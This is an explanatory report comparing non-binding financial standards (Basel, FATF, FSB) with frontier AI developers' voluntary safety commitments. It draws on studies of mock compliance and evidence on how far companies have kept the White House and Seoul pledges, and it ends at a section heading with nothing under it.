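# Do non-binding international standards change what frontier AI developers do?

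## Non-binding standards in finance and in frontier AI

Soft law means rules or standards that states, regulators or firms agree on without creating a legal obligation, so no court can order them to comply. Most international rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) are soft law: declarations by governments, codes of conduct, and public promises by the companies that train the models. Frontier developers made the first of these promises only in 2023, so it is hard to tell from AI alone whether such promises change what a company does. International finance offers a longer record, because bank supervisors have used non-binding standards since the 1970s and researchers have had time to measure the results.

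Unlike soft law, a treaty binds the states that ratify it. The legal scholar Matteo Ortino points out in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision* that binding international law mainly governs trade and foreign investment, while soft law and national law govern banking. National regulation binds people and firms in one country, and a regulator or court enforces it. Private technical standards are closer to soft law because nobody has to follow them, but soft law usually starts with a promise, whereas a firm can adopt a technical standard without having promised to. The main publishers of these standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies whose members are national standards institutes. They run a joint committee on AI in which 60 countries have one vote each, according to K4DD's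 *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a summary of research on technology governance.

Governments have practical reasons to prefer non-binding texts. K4DD observes that they are quicker to agree and easier to change than binding ones, and that they attract more participants because non-compliance carries no built-in penalty. Ortino also credits soft law with speed and flexibility, but argues that if a country can depart from a banking standard without legal penalty, domestic interests can more easily win when the country applies it. The lack of a penalty therefore attracts participants, but it is also a reason to doubt that their signatures matter much.

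### Who writes the financial standards

The central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich economies, founded the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974. It now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks or bank supervisors. Its members include the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the People's Bank of China, according to the Committee's *Organisation and governance*. The Committee is best known for its standards on bank capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose money. It adopted Basel I in 1988, replaced it with Basel II in 2004, and agreed Basel III after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Members decide by consensus, and under section 3 of the Committee's *Charter* their decisions "do not have legal force". However, they commit to applying the standards at home by an agreed date and to undergoing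 reviews of whether their rules match.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) deals with money laundering and with the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Governments established it in 1989, and about forty jurisdictions and regional organisations belong to it. They issue the FATF Recommendations, which set out the laws and controls a country should have against illicit money. Members also evaluate one another on whether they have the right laws and how well those laws work, and they publish the results. Under paragraph 48 of the FATF's *Mandate* (2019), the mandate creates no legal rights or obligations. The legal commentary *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012–2020* (2015) notes that the previous mandate also avoided the word "parties", the usual term for states that have joined a treaty. Yet the FATF counts more than 200 jurisdictions in the network it forms with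 nine regional bodies, all subject to the same standards and system of evaluation.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the other bodies. The leaders of the G20, a forum of large advanced and emerging economies, created it in 2009 to replace a weaker predecessor. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and market regulators from 24 jurisdictions and the European Union, along with the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and standard-setters such as the Basel Committee. The FSB writes principles to fill gaps that no other body covers, monitors whether members do what they agreed, organises peer reviews and reports to the G20. Members commit to implementing international financial standards, but Article 23 of the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) again excludes any legal obligation. According to Ortino, the G20 takes the political decisions, the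 FSB coordinates the technical bodies that act on them, and the Basel Committee works out the detailed standards for banks.

### How a standard reaches a bank

The Basel Committee publishes a draft of each new capital standard and normally allows 90 days for comment. Members then settle the text by consensus, and major decisions go to a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision for endorsement. Banks do not have to do anything up to this point.

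Each member jurisdiction then writes the standard into its own law through its usual rule-making procedure, by a deadline the Basel Committee sets. The national rule may be stricter than the Basel text. If a jurisdiction has to depart from the wording, the Committee expects its rule to stay as close as possible to the standard in substance and outcome. Once the rule is in force, a supervisor examines the banks and can order one with too little capital to raise more.

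Basel standards are voluntary for states, but they bind banks once a national regulator adopts them. It probably helps that the institutions that negotiate the standards often also supervise banks at home, as the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England do. National law and national supervisors similarly apply the FATF Recommendations to banks and other businesses that have to check their customers.

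The weak point is turning international standards into national rules. Ortino reports that many academics and regulators think this was the Basel system's largest institutional failing before 2007, more than how the Committee wrote its standards. Some jurisdictions did not fully adopt the standards they had agreed to, and others applied them unevenly.

### How a commitment reaches an AI developer

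AI companies often sign the international text themselves. The clearest case is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The sixteen initial signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out what the company treats as a dangerous capability or risk, how it tests for one and what it will do if it finds one.

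Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, a signatory sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explains how it chose them, and checks how close its models are to crossing them. It also sets out in advance what it will do if a model crosses one. It commits not to develop or deploy the model at all if nothing can bring the risk back below the threshold.

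On paper that is a demanding promise. But the company draws the line, and the company decides whether a model has crossed it. It should take input on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". It should also report publicly on how it carries out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or would reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Banking divides these jobs among several institutions:

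| | Bank capital | Frontier AI under the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who commits to the international text | Central banks and bank supervisors | The companies |
| Who sets the specific limits | The Basel Committee as a minimum, then national regulators | Each company, in its own safety framework |
| Who checks conduct | A national supervisor | The company, with outsiders where it involves them |
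| What can follow a breach | Orders and penalties under national law | Criticism, and whatever customers or investors choose to do |

A few jurisdictions have begun to require safety frameworks by law, but the Seoul text itself provides for no supervisor.

### The AI texts since 2023

Seoul is one of a growing number of agreements. The main ones, in order of date, are these:

- White House voluntary commitments, July 2023. Seven US companies promised the Biden administration that they would test models for security risks before release, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.
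- G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023. The G7 governments listed eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as reducing risks throughout a model's life and reporting its capabilities and limits. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, added a reporting framework in February 2025: companies that choose to take part answer a common questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers.
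- Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024. Companies promised safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk.
- New Delhi declaration, February 2026. Governments called for secure, trustworthy and robust AI. It had the support of 86 countries and two international organisations but contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).
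- New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, February 2026. Fortune (2026) described two voluntary commitments by leading AI companies at the same summit. Under one of them, companies will gather evidence on how people use AI in practice, as reported in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’*.
- White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported.
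- Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November 2026. Ten companies and six states signed, and the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. The text sets no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, pointed out.
- Dumfries House Principles, December 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that accepted ten principles for "responsible development". The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

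Developers have kept such promises unevenly. The AI agreements also differ from financial standards in who takes part. The United States and China both sit on the Basel Committee and the FSB, so the two largest economies help write the financial standards and commit to applying them. Neither signed the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains no concrete commitments.

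Companies also choose which texts to sign. Google and Meta signed in Seoul and at the White House but not in Paris. The September accord is a domestic arrangement between a president and six US companies. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it to mean that the United States will stay with self-regulation for large developers. Britain, by contrast, wants to bring AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That would put them before the group that created the FSB.

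### Finance as a model for AI

The idea of borrowing from finance is older than most of these texts. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, proposed an international organisation to set safety standards for advanced AI and help governments apply them. It named the FATF as a precedent, along with the UN's civil aviation organisation and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It argued that because AI products and the harm from misuse or accidents cross borders, one country's regulation may not protect even its own citizens. It added that a common standard would save each national regulator from working out the rules alone and would put some pressure on countries that had none.

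The FATF also appealed to Ho and colleagues as a middle course on monitoring, between self-reporting by participants and inspections of large data centres, similar to inspections of nuclear reactors. It examines whether governments have adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. The Seoul commitments are close to self-reporting. The gap is wider still because the FATF evaluates governments, so copying it would require national AI regulators whose work could be evaluated.

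While he chaired the Basel Committee from 2019 to 2024, Pablo Hernández de Cos, then governor of the Bank of Spain, urged world leaders to use financial regulation as a blueprint for AI, according to the technology news site Verdict. The site pointed to transparency, risk management and robust governance as the parts that might carry over. Wilson Chan of the data company Permutable AI, whom Verdict interviewed, compared banks' stress tests with the risk assessments AI developers could carry out.

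Others Verdict interviewed were unconvinced. Suneet Muru, an analyst at GlobalData, thought the aims were too different, because financial regulators had recently acted mostly to protect the financial system from shocks such as the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Luke Budka of the consultancy Definition objected that people already run open models on their own computers, out of any regulator's reach, and that countries would never agree on rules. The point about open models is a good argument against rules for users but a weaker one against rules for developers, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power and few companies can do it. A standard could still apply to those companies before they release a model, though it could do little about copies afterwards.

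The record in finance is also mixed. Ortino argues that the Basel standards failed to prevent the crisis of 2007–2008 and contributed to it. Ho and colleagues write that many countries outside the FATF's full membership adopt its standards because they see them as in their own interest. That interest might be in reducing money laundering, or in avoiding the penalties that lenders and trading partners impose on countries with a bad reputation. An AI standard could easily copy the FATF's text and evaluations, but it could not reproduce the pressure from lenders.

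Banks and governments did change their conduct in some cases. The cause may have been the non-binding standard itself, the national law behind it, the supervisor, the published reviews, or markets that treated those that were slow to comply worse. The useful question is which of these changed their conduct, and whether the same causes exist for a company that trains frontier AI.

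## Compliance in substance and compliance on paper

When people say that a country complies with a banking standard, they may mean that it has written the standard into its rules, that its banks do what the standard requires, that the banks do so because of the standard, or that the banks have become safer. Each of these can be true without the next.

Adoption means writing a standard into a law, a rule or a company policy. It is the easiest to measure, because a researcher only has to compare two texts. Substantive compliance means that conduct matches the standard, whatever the reason. Vietnam had adoption without substantive compliance. In 2010 its central bank required banks to hold capital equal to at least 9% of their loans and other assets, weighted by risk, which was one percentage point above the Basel minimum. In 2011 the larger and stronger banks often reported capital ratios of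 around 10%, while many weak banks that later had to merge or restructure reported higher ratios, in some cases over 30%. Que-Giang Tran-Thi and Tu-Anh Vu-Thanh describe the case in a chapter of *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones, 2020), and write that the central bank let banks use falsified data.

Banks can also comply in substance for reasons other than the standard. According to Jones, banks in most developing countries hold more capital than the Basel minimum because lending there is risky and national regulators already require it. More than a third of African regulators set higher capital requirements than Basel II or Basel III. Banks in those countries meet the international minimum, but they would probably hold the same capital without it.

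Finally, a standard can change conduct without improving the outcome. After Mexico's 1994 financial crisis, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) wrote a standard on which economic data governments should publish, so that investors could see trouble coming. Thailand began publishing data under it in September 1996, and probably would not have done so without the standard. Its currency still collapsed the following July. Walter (2004), in *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards*, concludes that by then it was clear that transparency alone would not prevent crises.

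A country can also do well while complying poorly. Varga, in a thesis on South Korea and Malaysia, found that both economies grew although they enforced banking and corporate governance standards poorly, and argued that compliance was not crucial to their growth. Growth is a loose measure of whether banking standards work, since an economy can grow for years on bad loans, but the two cases are a reason not to infer compliance from good results.

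To find out whether a non-binding standard changes conduct, researchers need to know what the same government, bank or company would have done without it. Neither adoption nor a high compliance rate reveals this counterfactual.

### Why high compliance may show little

If a town set its speed limit at 200 kilometres an hour, nearly every driver would comply, but hardly anyone would drive differently. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised this problem for research on treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states mostly sign agreements that require little of them. They were replying to scholars who had observed that states mostly keep their agreements although penalties are rare, and had concluded that penalties matter little. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would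 have done without it. If most agreements are shallow, a good record of compliance with them is almost no evidence of how states would treat a deep one.

Their argument rests on a repeated game in which states can punish each other for cheating. A much simplified version is that a party has reason to comply when

*c* < *p* × *L*

where *c* is what compliance costs, *p* is the probability that others notice a breach, and *L* is what the party loses if they do. A deeper agreement raises *c*. If *p* and *L* stay where they are, at some point it pays to cheat. When *c* is close to zero, on the other hand, even a feeble penalty is enough, and an observer may wrongly conclude that penalties are unnecessary.

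Compliance is weaker evidence of a standard's effect when the standard is voluntary, because companies that expect compliance to be expensive can stay out, or can join and water down the text. A company that already tests its models can sign a promise to test them and carry on as before. Its compliance would be real but would not show that the promise had any effect. Better evidence would be that the company changed its earlier plans or acted differently from a similar company that had not signed.

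A shallow promise may still be worth having, because a company that promises to keep doing something easy may later find it burdensome. Only then could the promise change what the company does.

### Unwilling or unable

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom give an enforcement explanation of non-compliance, in which states break rules when they benefit from doing so. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes gave the best-known managerial explanation in *On Compliance* (1993). They argued that most states intend to keep their agreements and fail because the text is ambiguous, because they lack staff or money, or because the changes take longer than expected. They recommended clearer rules, more openness about what each state is doing, and technical help, and thought sanctions were mostly a waste of effort.

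If the managerial view is right, breaches should be most common in poor countries and under vague or complicated rules, and they should decline with training and time. If the enforcement view is right, breaches should be most common where compliance is expensive and hard to check, even in countries with plenty of skilled officials. Training would do little to prevent these breaches, but a higher chance of detection or a larger penalty would reduce them.

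Banking has produced examples of both. In 1999 Vietnam's central bank misread the Basel definition of Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind. Basel I let banks count lower-quality capital towards the 8% minimum, but the Vietnamese rule demanded 8% in Tier 1 alone. The country's banks could not meet it, and nobody gained from the mistake. Japan had ample expertise, but its regulators let banks count deferred tax assets as Tier 1 capital. These are mostly past losses that a bank can set against tax on future profits, so they are worth little to a bank that never returns to profit. Walter reports that by 2003 they made up more than half of the Tier 1 capital of the major Japanese banks, and all of it at two of the top seven. According to a rating agency he cites, applying the American limit on these assets would probably have forced most of the important banks to close, recapitalise or accept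 nationalisation.

It can be difficult to tell whether a government is unwilling to comply or unable to. A government that does not want strict supervision can underfund its supervisors and then blame them. Jones points to the Philippines, where an earlier study found that a strong and respected central bank had a weak bank supervision department, and attributed the weakness to the interests of powerful families. Walter adds that a government that promised reforms in return for an IMF loan has a strong incentive to present a failure as outside its control.

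### East Asia after the 1997 crisis

The most detailed account of feigned compliance is political economist Andrew Walter's study of financial standards in East Asia. The crisis that began in Thailand in July 1997 spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. Western governments and the IMF blamed weak supervision and lending to well-connected firms. Their remedy was a set of twelve key standards in areas such as banking supervision, accounting, corporate governance and economic data. By January 2001 the full collection contained 71 specific standards. The IMF made some of these reforms conditions of its rescue loans, and the World Bank helped assess countries' progress. Both expected investors to reward countries that complied.

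In *Governing finance*, Walter (2008) found that the four countries he studied complied on paper to varying degrees. He called this mock compliance, in which a government adopts a standard and claims to follow it while officials and firms largely go on as before. The book covers banking supervision in Indonesia, corporate governance in Thailand, both in Malaysia, and both plus financial disclosure in South Korea.

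In the 2004 paper, Walter set out several points at which compliance can fail. Parliament may refuse to pass the law. The government may pass it and then tell supervisors to enforce it leniently, which economists call regulatory forbearance. Officials may lack the skill to apply the rule, or may take bribes not to, and firms may evade it. A failed vote in parliament is public, but an investor in London or New York will find the other failures hard to detect or tell apart.

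His explanation starts with the cost of compliance to private firms. Families controlled many of the large firms in the region, often through chains of companies that hid who owned what, and banks lent on the strength of personal relationships. Disclosure rules threatened these arrangements. After the crisis, many banks also had too little capital, and many borrowers could not repay. A bank that valued its loans honestly would have had to raise new capital or close, and its customers would have lost their credit.

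Strict banking rules quickly cost banks and their borrowers a lot of money, whereas the benefit, a more stable economy, comes later and is spread over everyone. Weak banks therefore fight harder against a rule that may close them than strong banks fight for it. The finance ministry may side with the weak banks if it would have to pay for rescuing them. But the government also wants to satisfy the IMF and foreign investors. A severe crisis strengthens both pressures, because the country needs outside money more and its banks are less able to afford compliance.

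A government can resolve the conflict by formally adopting a standard and quietly holding back on enforcement, provided outsiders cannot easily tell. Walter therefore expected governments to feign compliance when it was both expensive for firms and hard to observe. If compliance is cheap, a government may as well comply. If it is expensive but easy to check, pretending brings little benefit, so the government must either comply or openly refuse. In the inequality above, high costs raise *c* and poor visibility lowers *p*. Walter classed banking supervision, corporate governance, accounting and anti-money-laundering standards as expensive and hard to observe, and the IMF's data standard as cheap and easy to observe.

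All four crisis countries met the data standard within about three years of the crisis. The IMF posts a simple yes or no for each country on a public website, so anyone can check. The record on bank capital looked equally good, until one compared it with what Moody's, a credit rating agency, thought of the same banks:

| | IMF data standard met | Average reported capital ratio, early 2002 | Moody's rating of banks' financial strength, March 2003 |
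|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | June 2000 | 19.3% | E |
| Malaysia | September 2000 | 12.6% | D+ |
| South Korea | November 1999 | 10.8% | D− |
| Thailand | May 2000 | 13.1% | D− |
| United States, for comparison | | 12.4% | B |

Moody's ratings run from A, the strongest, to E, and leave out the chance of a government rescue. Indonesia's banks looked much safer than American banks by reported capital, but Moody's put them in its lowest category. That gap is too large for the capital ratios to be a good guide to the banks' health, though it does not measure mock compliance exactly, because ratings reflect more than capital.

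Walter explained how Thai banks reported such good ratios. When a bank agreed new terms with a borrower who had stopped paying, it could at first count the loan as healthy again after three months of payments, compared with six in the United States. From April 2000, some loans qualified immediately. Loans counted as healthy needed smaller reserves against losses, so reported profits and capital went up. Banks could also reduce their reserves by counting the property a borrower had pledged, which Thai rules valued at its probable price under "normal market conditions", although such conditions hardly existed after the crisis. Thai regulators also let banks count some expensive hybrid debt as core capital, contrary to American practice.

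Thai Danu Bank was subject to two sets of rules because it belonged to DBS, a Singaporean group. Singapore's regulator made DBS disclose how the Thai bank would look under Singapore's loan classification rules. Its bad loans were about five times higher under Singapore's standards, and it was technically insolvent, although it had positive net assets under Thai accounting. This is only one bank, and Walter generalizes from it only on the condition that it was representative. Still, it is the clearest evidence in the paper, because the loans and borrowers were the same and only the rules differed.

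Accounting standards fit the theory less well. By the end of 2003, eight of ten major East Asian economies had met the data standard, but none had fully adopted international or American accounting standards. These countries mostly did not pretend to follow the international accounting standards. They adjusted their own rules and let some companies use the international ones, and Malaysia announced that it intended to move closer to them. Walter argues that outside pressure to adopt accounting standards was fairly weak, whereas a country without an 8% capital ratio would have alarmed investors. Mock compliance therefore seems to require not only that real compliance is costly and hard to observe, but also that outsiders insist on the appearance of it, since governments can otherwise decline to adopt the standard.

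Differences within the region also help to separate the causes. The gap between compliance on paper and in practice was somewhat smaller in South Korea than in the other crisis countries, and much smaller in Singapore and Hong Kong. Walter attributes this to banks in Singapore and Hong Kong coming out of the crisis in better shape, so that they could afford to comply. Wealth does not explain the difference, because Japan was rich and feigned compliance, and neither does independent supervision, which Singapore lacked. However, the comparison involves only a handful of places, and Singapore and Hong Kong also depend on their reputation as financial centres, which gives them an unusually strong reason to be honest about their banks.

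Both set their minimum ratio at 12% instead of 8%. If a country's neighbours can fake compliance with the minimum, exceeding it by a wide margin is one way to stand out. *Gold-plating will stay common, academic argues*, a report in the trade publication Risk.net on a talk Walter gave years later, describes him telling banks to expect national rules stricter than Basel III. So competition between countries does not always push standards down to the minimum. But a high ratio only works as a signal if investors believe the accounts behind it, as Indonesia's 19.3% shows.

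The IMF and World Bank were supposed to provide outside scrutiny, but their assessments were voluntary, governments could decline to publish them, and published versions could leave out sensitive information. By February 2004, South Korea had published nine reports, while Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand had published none. Market analysts found the published reports late and too dense to use. The two institutions also had reasons to keep quiet, since announcing that a country's banks were short of capital could start a run on those banks and damage relations with its government.

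Walter accepts that lenient enforcement may be the only workable policy when strict enforcement would close much of the banking system, and that a demanding standard may strengthen domestic reformers over time. But he worries about what governments did while they pretended to comply. The IMF's programmes required Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand to free up their financial sectors further, on the assumption that better supervision would contain the risks. If that supervision existed mainly on paper, the risks grew without the expected protection.

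### Basel standards as a badge

More recent evidence comes from poorer countries that faced less direct pressure. Emily Jones of Oxford University and thirteen co-authors followed Basel standards in ten developing countries and a monetary union of eight West African states, interviewing more than 200 regulators, bankers and experts. They wanted to explain why these places adopted Basel II and III at all, since the Basel Committee designed both for huge international banks. Under Basel I a clerk could work out a bank's required capital on the back of an envelope, but under Basel II a large bank may need more than 200 million calculations. Even the IMF and the World Bank advised countries with limited supervisory capacity to take their time. Yet by January 2019 ten of the eleven had put at least one component of Basel II or III into their rules, up from three in 2015.

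Jones concludes that countries rarely adopted the standards mainly to reduce financial risk. Politicians in Rwanda and Ghana hoped to turn their countries into regional financial centres and wanted to show investors that their banking rules were up to date. Large banks in Pakistan were expanding abroad and needed foreign regulators to trust them. Elsewhere the push came from central bankers who met colleagues already using the standards, or from the IMF. Foreign banks operating in these countries mostly did not lobby for the standards, even though they already followed them at home.

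A government that adopts a standard to impress outsiders can save effort by adopting only part of it. Investors and foreign regulators use adoption as a shortcut for judging a country's supervision, and Jones thinks they are unlikely to notice which parts are missing. They are even less likely to notice if the government adopts all the rules but doesn't enforce them. The book classifies three of its cases, Angola, Vietnam and Nigeria, as mock compliance.

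Angola is the starkest example of compliance on paper. It exports oil and imports most of its goods, so its banks depend on foreign banks to make payments in dollars. After 2014, as oil prices fell and American authorities pursued money laundering, foreign banks began to cut off Angolan banks. Angola's central bank responded by drafting forty-one regulations within about two years, including a version of Basel II that took effect in 2016. But the state-owned banks served to reward political supporters. The largest of them lent to senior politicians and military officers, often without collateral, and about 30% of its loans were impaired in 2017.

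Rebecca Engebretsen and Ricardo Soares de Oliveira, who wrote the Angola chapter in Jones, found that the central bank enforced the rules selectively. Most private banks had been cautious lenders and could comply easily. The public banks fell behind, and the central bank moved their deadlines. A foreign banker complained of being "saddled with paperwork" while public banks got away with serious gaps for political reasons. The central bank did lack skilled staff, which fits the managerial explanation, but banks and regulators had been hiring foreign consultants for years to make up for the shortage. Engebretsen and Soares de Oliveira think the main obstacle was that nobody in power wanted to change how the public banks lent.

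Angola's Basel II rules probably did not convince the people they were meant for. In December 2016, months after Angola issued them, the last foreign supplier of dollar banknotes stopped serving the country. Low oil prices had also made the business less profitable, so the supplier's exit can't be attributed only to distrust of Angola's rules. But it fits Jones's view that a country already known for lax supervision gains little from adopting a more sophisticated standard until its politics visibly change.

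In Vietnam, the extent to which compliance was a pretence varied with the health of the banks. Officially, 3.2% of all loans were bad in June 2011, but the rating agency Fitch estimated about 13%. The central bank later admitted that the share had reached 17.2% at times in 2012. That year the prime minister approved a bank repair plan that relied on Basel II, and the central bank issued rules that let banks look healthier by reclassifying their debts. In 2014 the central bank chose ten banks to pilot Basel II by the end of 2015, then dropped the timetable when they could not meet the requirements. The large state-owned commercial banks reported capital ratios of about 9%, which would have fallen below 8% under Basel II.

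By 2016 the government believed the danger of bank failures had passed. The central bank issued a stricter capital rule, due to take effect in 2020, and Tran-Thi and Vu-Thanh saw the pilot banks working seriously to meet it. This supports Walter's emphasis on cost, because the banks and their regulator took compliance more seriously as it became cheaper for the banks. It also means that mock compliance can be a stage on the way to real compliance, although in Vietnam this took well over a decade.

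Nigeria's regulators, by contrast, sincerely favoured Basel II, and the country's large international banks welcomed it. The regulators enforced it slowly because strict application would have forced them to step in at several fragile local banks, which politicians opposed and which risked causing a panic. Ethiopia adopted no part of Basel II or III. Its government wanted to direct credit itself, and its banks had so little business abroad that the government did not need to feign compliance.

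The other seven cases should not count as successes by default. Jones mainly measures which rules countries adopted, because comparing texts is easier than observing what banks do, and judges enforcement from interviews and other qualitative evidence. Pakistan had adopted fourteen of eighteen components, more than any other country in the group, but that count covers only its written rules. These cases are therefore stronger evidence that a non-binding standard can change a country's laws than that it can change what its banks do.

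### A test for mock compliance

These studies suggest four things to check before assuming that those who adopt a standard follow it: how demanding real compliance is, how much of it outsiders can see, who verifies it, and what happens after a failure. Here they are for the Basel capital rule in Thailand after 1997, and for an invented sentence typical of AI companies' safety frameworks: "We will not release a model that reaches a critical capability level until adequate safeguards are in place."

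| | Bank capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets | No release without adequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Weak banks have to admit losses, then raise money or close | Almost nothing until a model nears the critical level, then delay and lost revenue |
| Visibility | Outsiders see the ratio, but not what the loans are really worth | Outsiders see the release and any published test results, but not how well the safeguards work |
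| Who checks | A central bank under pressure to keep banks open | The company, and any outside testers it lets in |
| After a failure | Regulators can act against the bank, but the government may have to pay for a rescue | Criticism and lost business, unless a law makes the promise enforceable |

The answers show where someone could comply only on paper, but showing that anyone did so requires evidence about conduct. Singapore applied a stricter version of the same capital rule, and its banks had enough money to meet it.

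How much a company loses by complying with its safety framework changes over time. As long as no model comes near the critical level, every company that publishes the promise complies with it. This is the selection problem again, because we can learn nothing about the promise from perfect compliance. Once a model comes near that level, the company has a great deal to lose by waiting, but it can avoid waiting without openly breaking its word. It can decide that the test results fall just short of "critical", or that its existing safeguards are "adequate". Thai banks did much the same when they reclassified bad loans as healthy.

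A promise to publish a safety framework, by contrast, takes little effort to keep, and anyone can check whether the document exists. It resembles the IMF's data standard in both respects, so companies will probably keep it in most cases. Scores that give companies credit for having a framework will therefore tend to be higher than scores based on what they did when a model became dangerous.

Thai Danu Bank was exposed because a regulator in another country required a second set of figures for the same loans, using stricter definitions. The equivalent for a safety framework would be an outside tester who has full access to the model, applies a definition of "adequate" that the company did not write, and publishes the result before the release.

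## What AI developers did after making voluntary commitments

The evidence since 2023 shows much more about what AI companies published than about how they acted, because outsiders can read the companies' documents but rarely see how they decide to train or release a model.

### The White House commitments

In September 2023, eight companies joined the seven original signatories of the White House voluntary commitments, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it did what the indicator described. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and anything published after 31 December 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations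 of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

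Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because both had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Companies scored worst on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The figures differ only because Palantir gets no points in one count and full marks in the other. In both counts, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero.

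A company that scored zero may still protect its weights. Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. Some signatories hardly train models at all. High scores can mislead too. The watermarking average was 92% partly because companies that make no audio or images got full marks. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

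The scores also have no baseline, because nobody scored the same companies in June 2023. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. If so, the difference reflects which companies signed early rather than the effect of signing. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum's guidance on carrying out safety commitments may have helped its members, but companies that already took safety seriously were also the most likely to join.

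### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they called for a particular document by a particular date. Signatories were to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four companies have joined the original sixteen. An index of the results, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, comes from a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and that first proposed such frameworks in 2023. It sorts the twenty signatories as follows, with the published frameworks divided here by date:

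| | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published one afterwards | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

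Twelve signatories (60%) did what they had promised, at least in form, by publishing a safety framework. All twelve had done so by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), which collected every public version of the frameworks in September 2026, found that no other signatory had published one in the eighteen months since.

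The UK government's announcement of the commitments highlighted the participation of companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. G42, an Emirati company, published a framework, but the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute did not. None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) has published one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular review of company safety practices, reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and France's Mistral still had none in June 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed and have no framework either, so signing made no visible difference to whether these five Chinese developers published one.

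A company can also publish a framework that lacks the risk thresholds and stopping conditions it promised in Seoul. In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements*, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's, G42's, Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's had all three. Cohere's had none. On a fairly strict reading, then, six of the twenty signatories had published what they promised.

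It is harder to tell whether developers act on their frameworks. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. The institute based Anthropic's entry on the company's own answer to a survey.

### Why a breach is hard to prove

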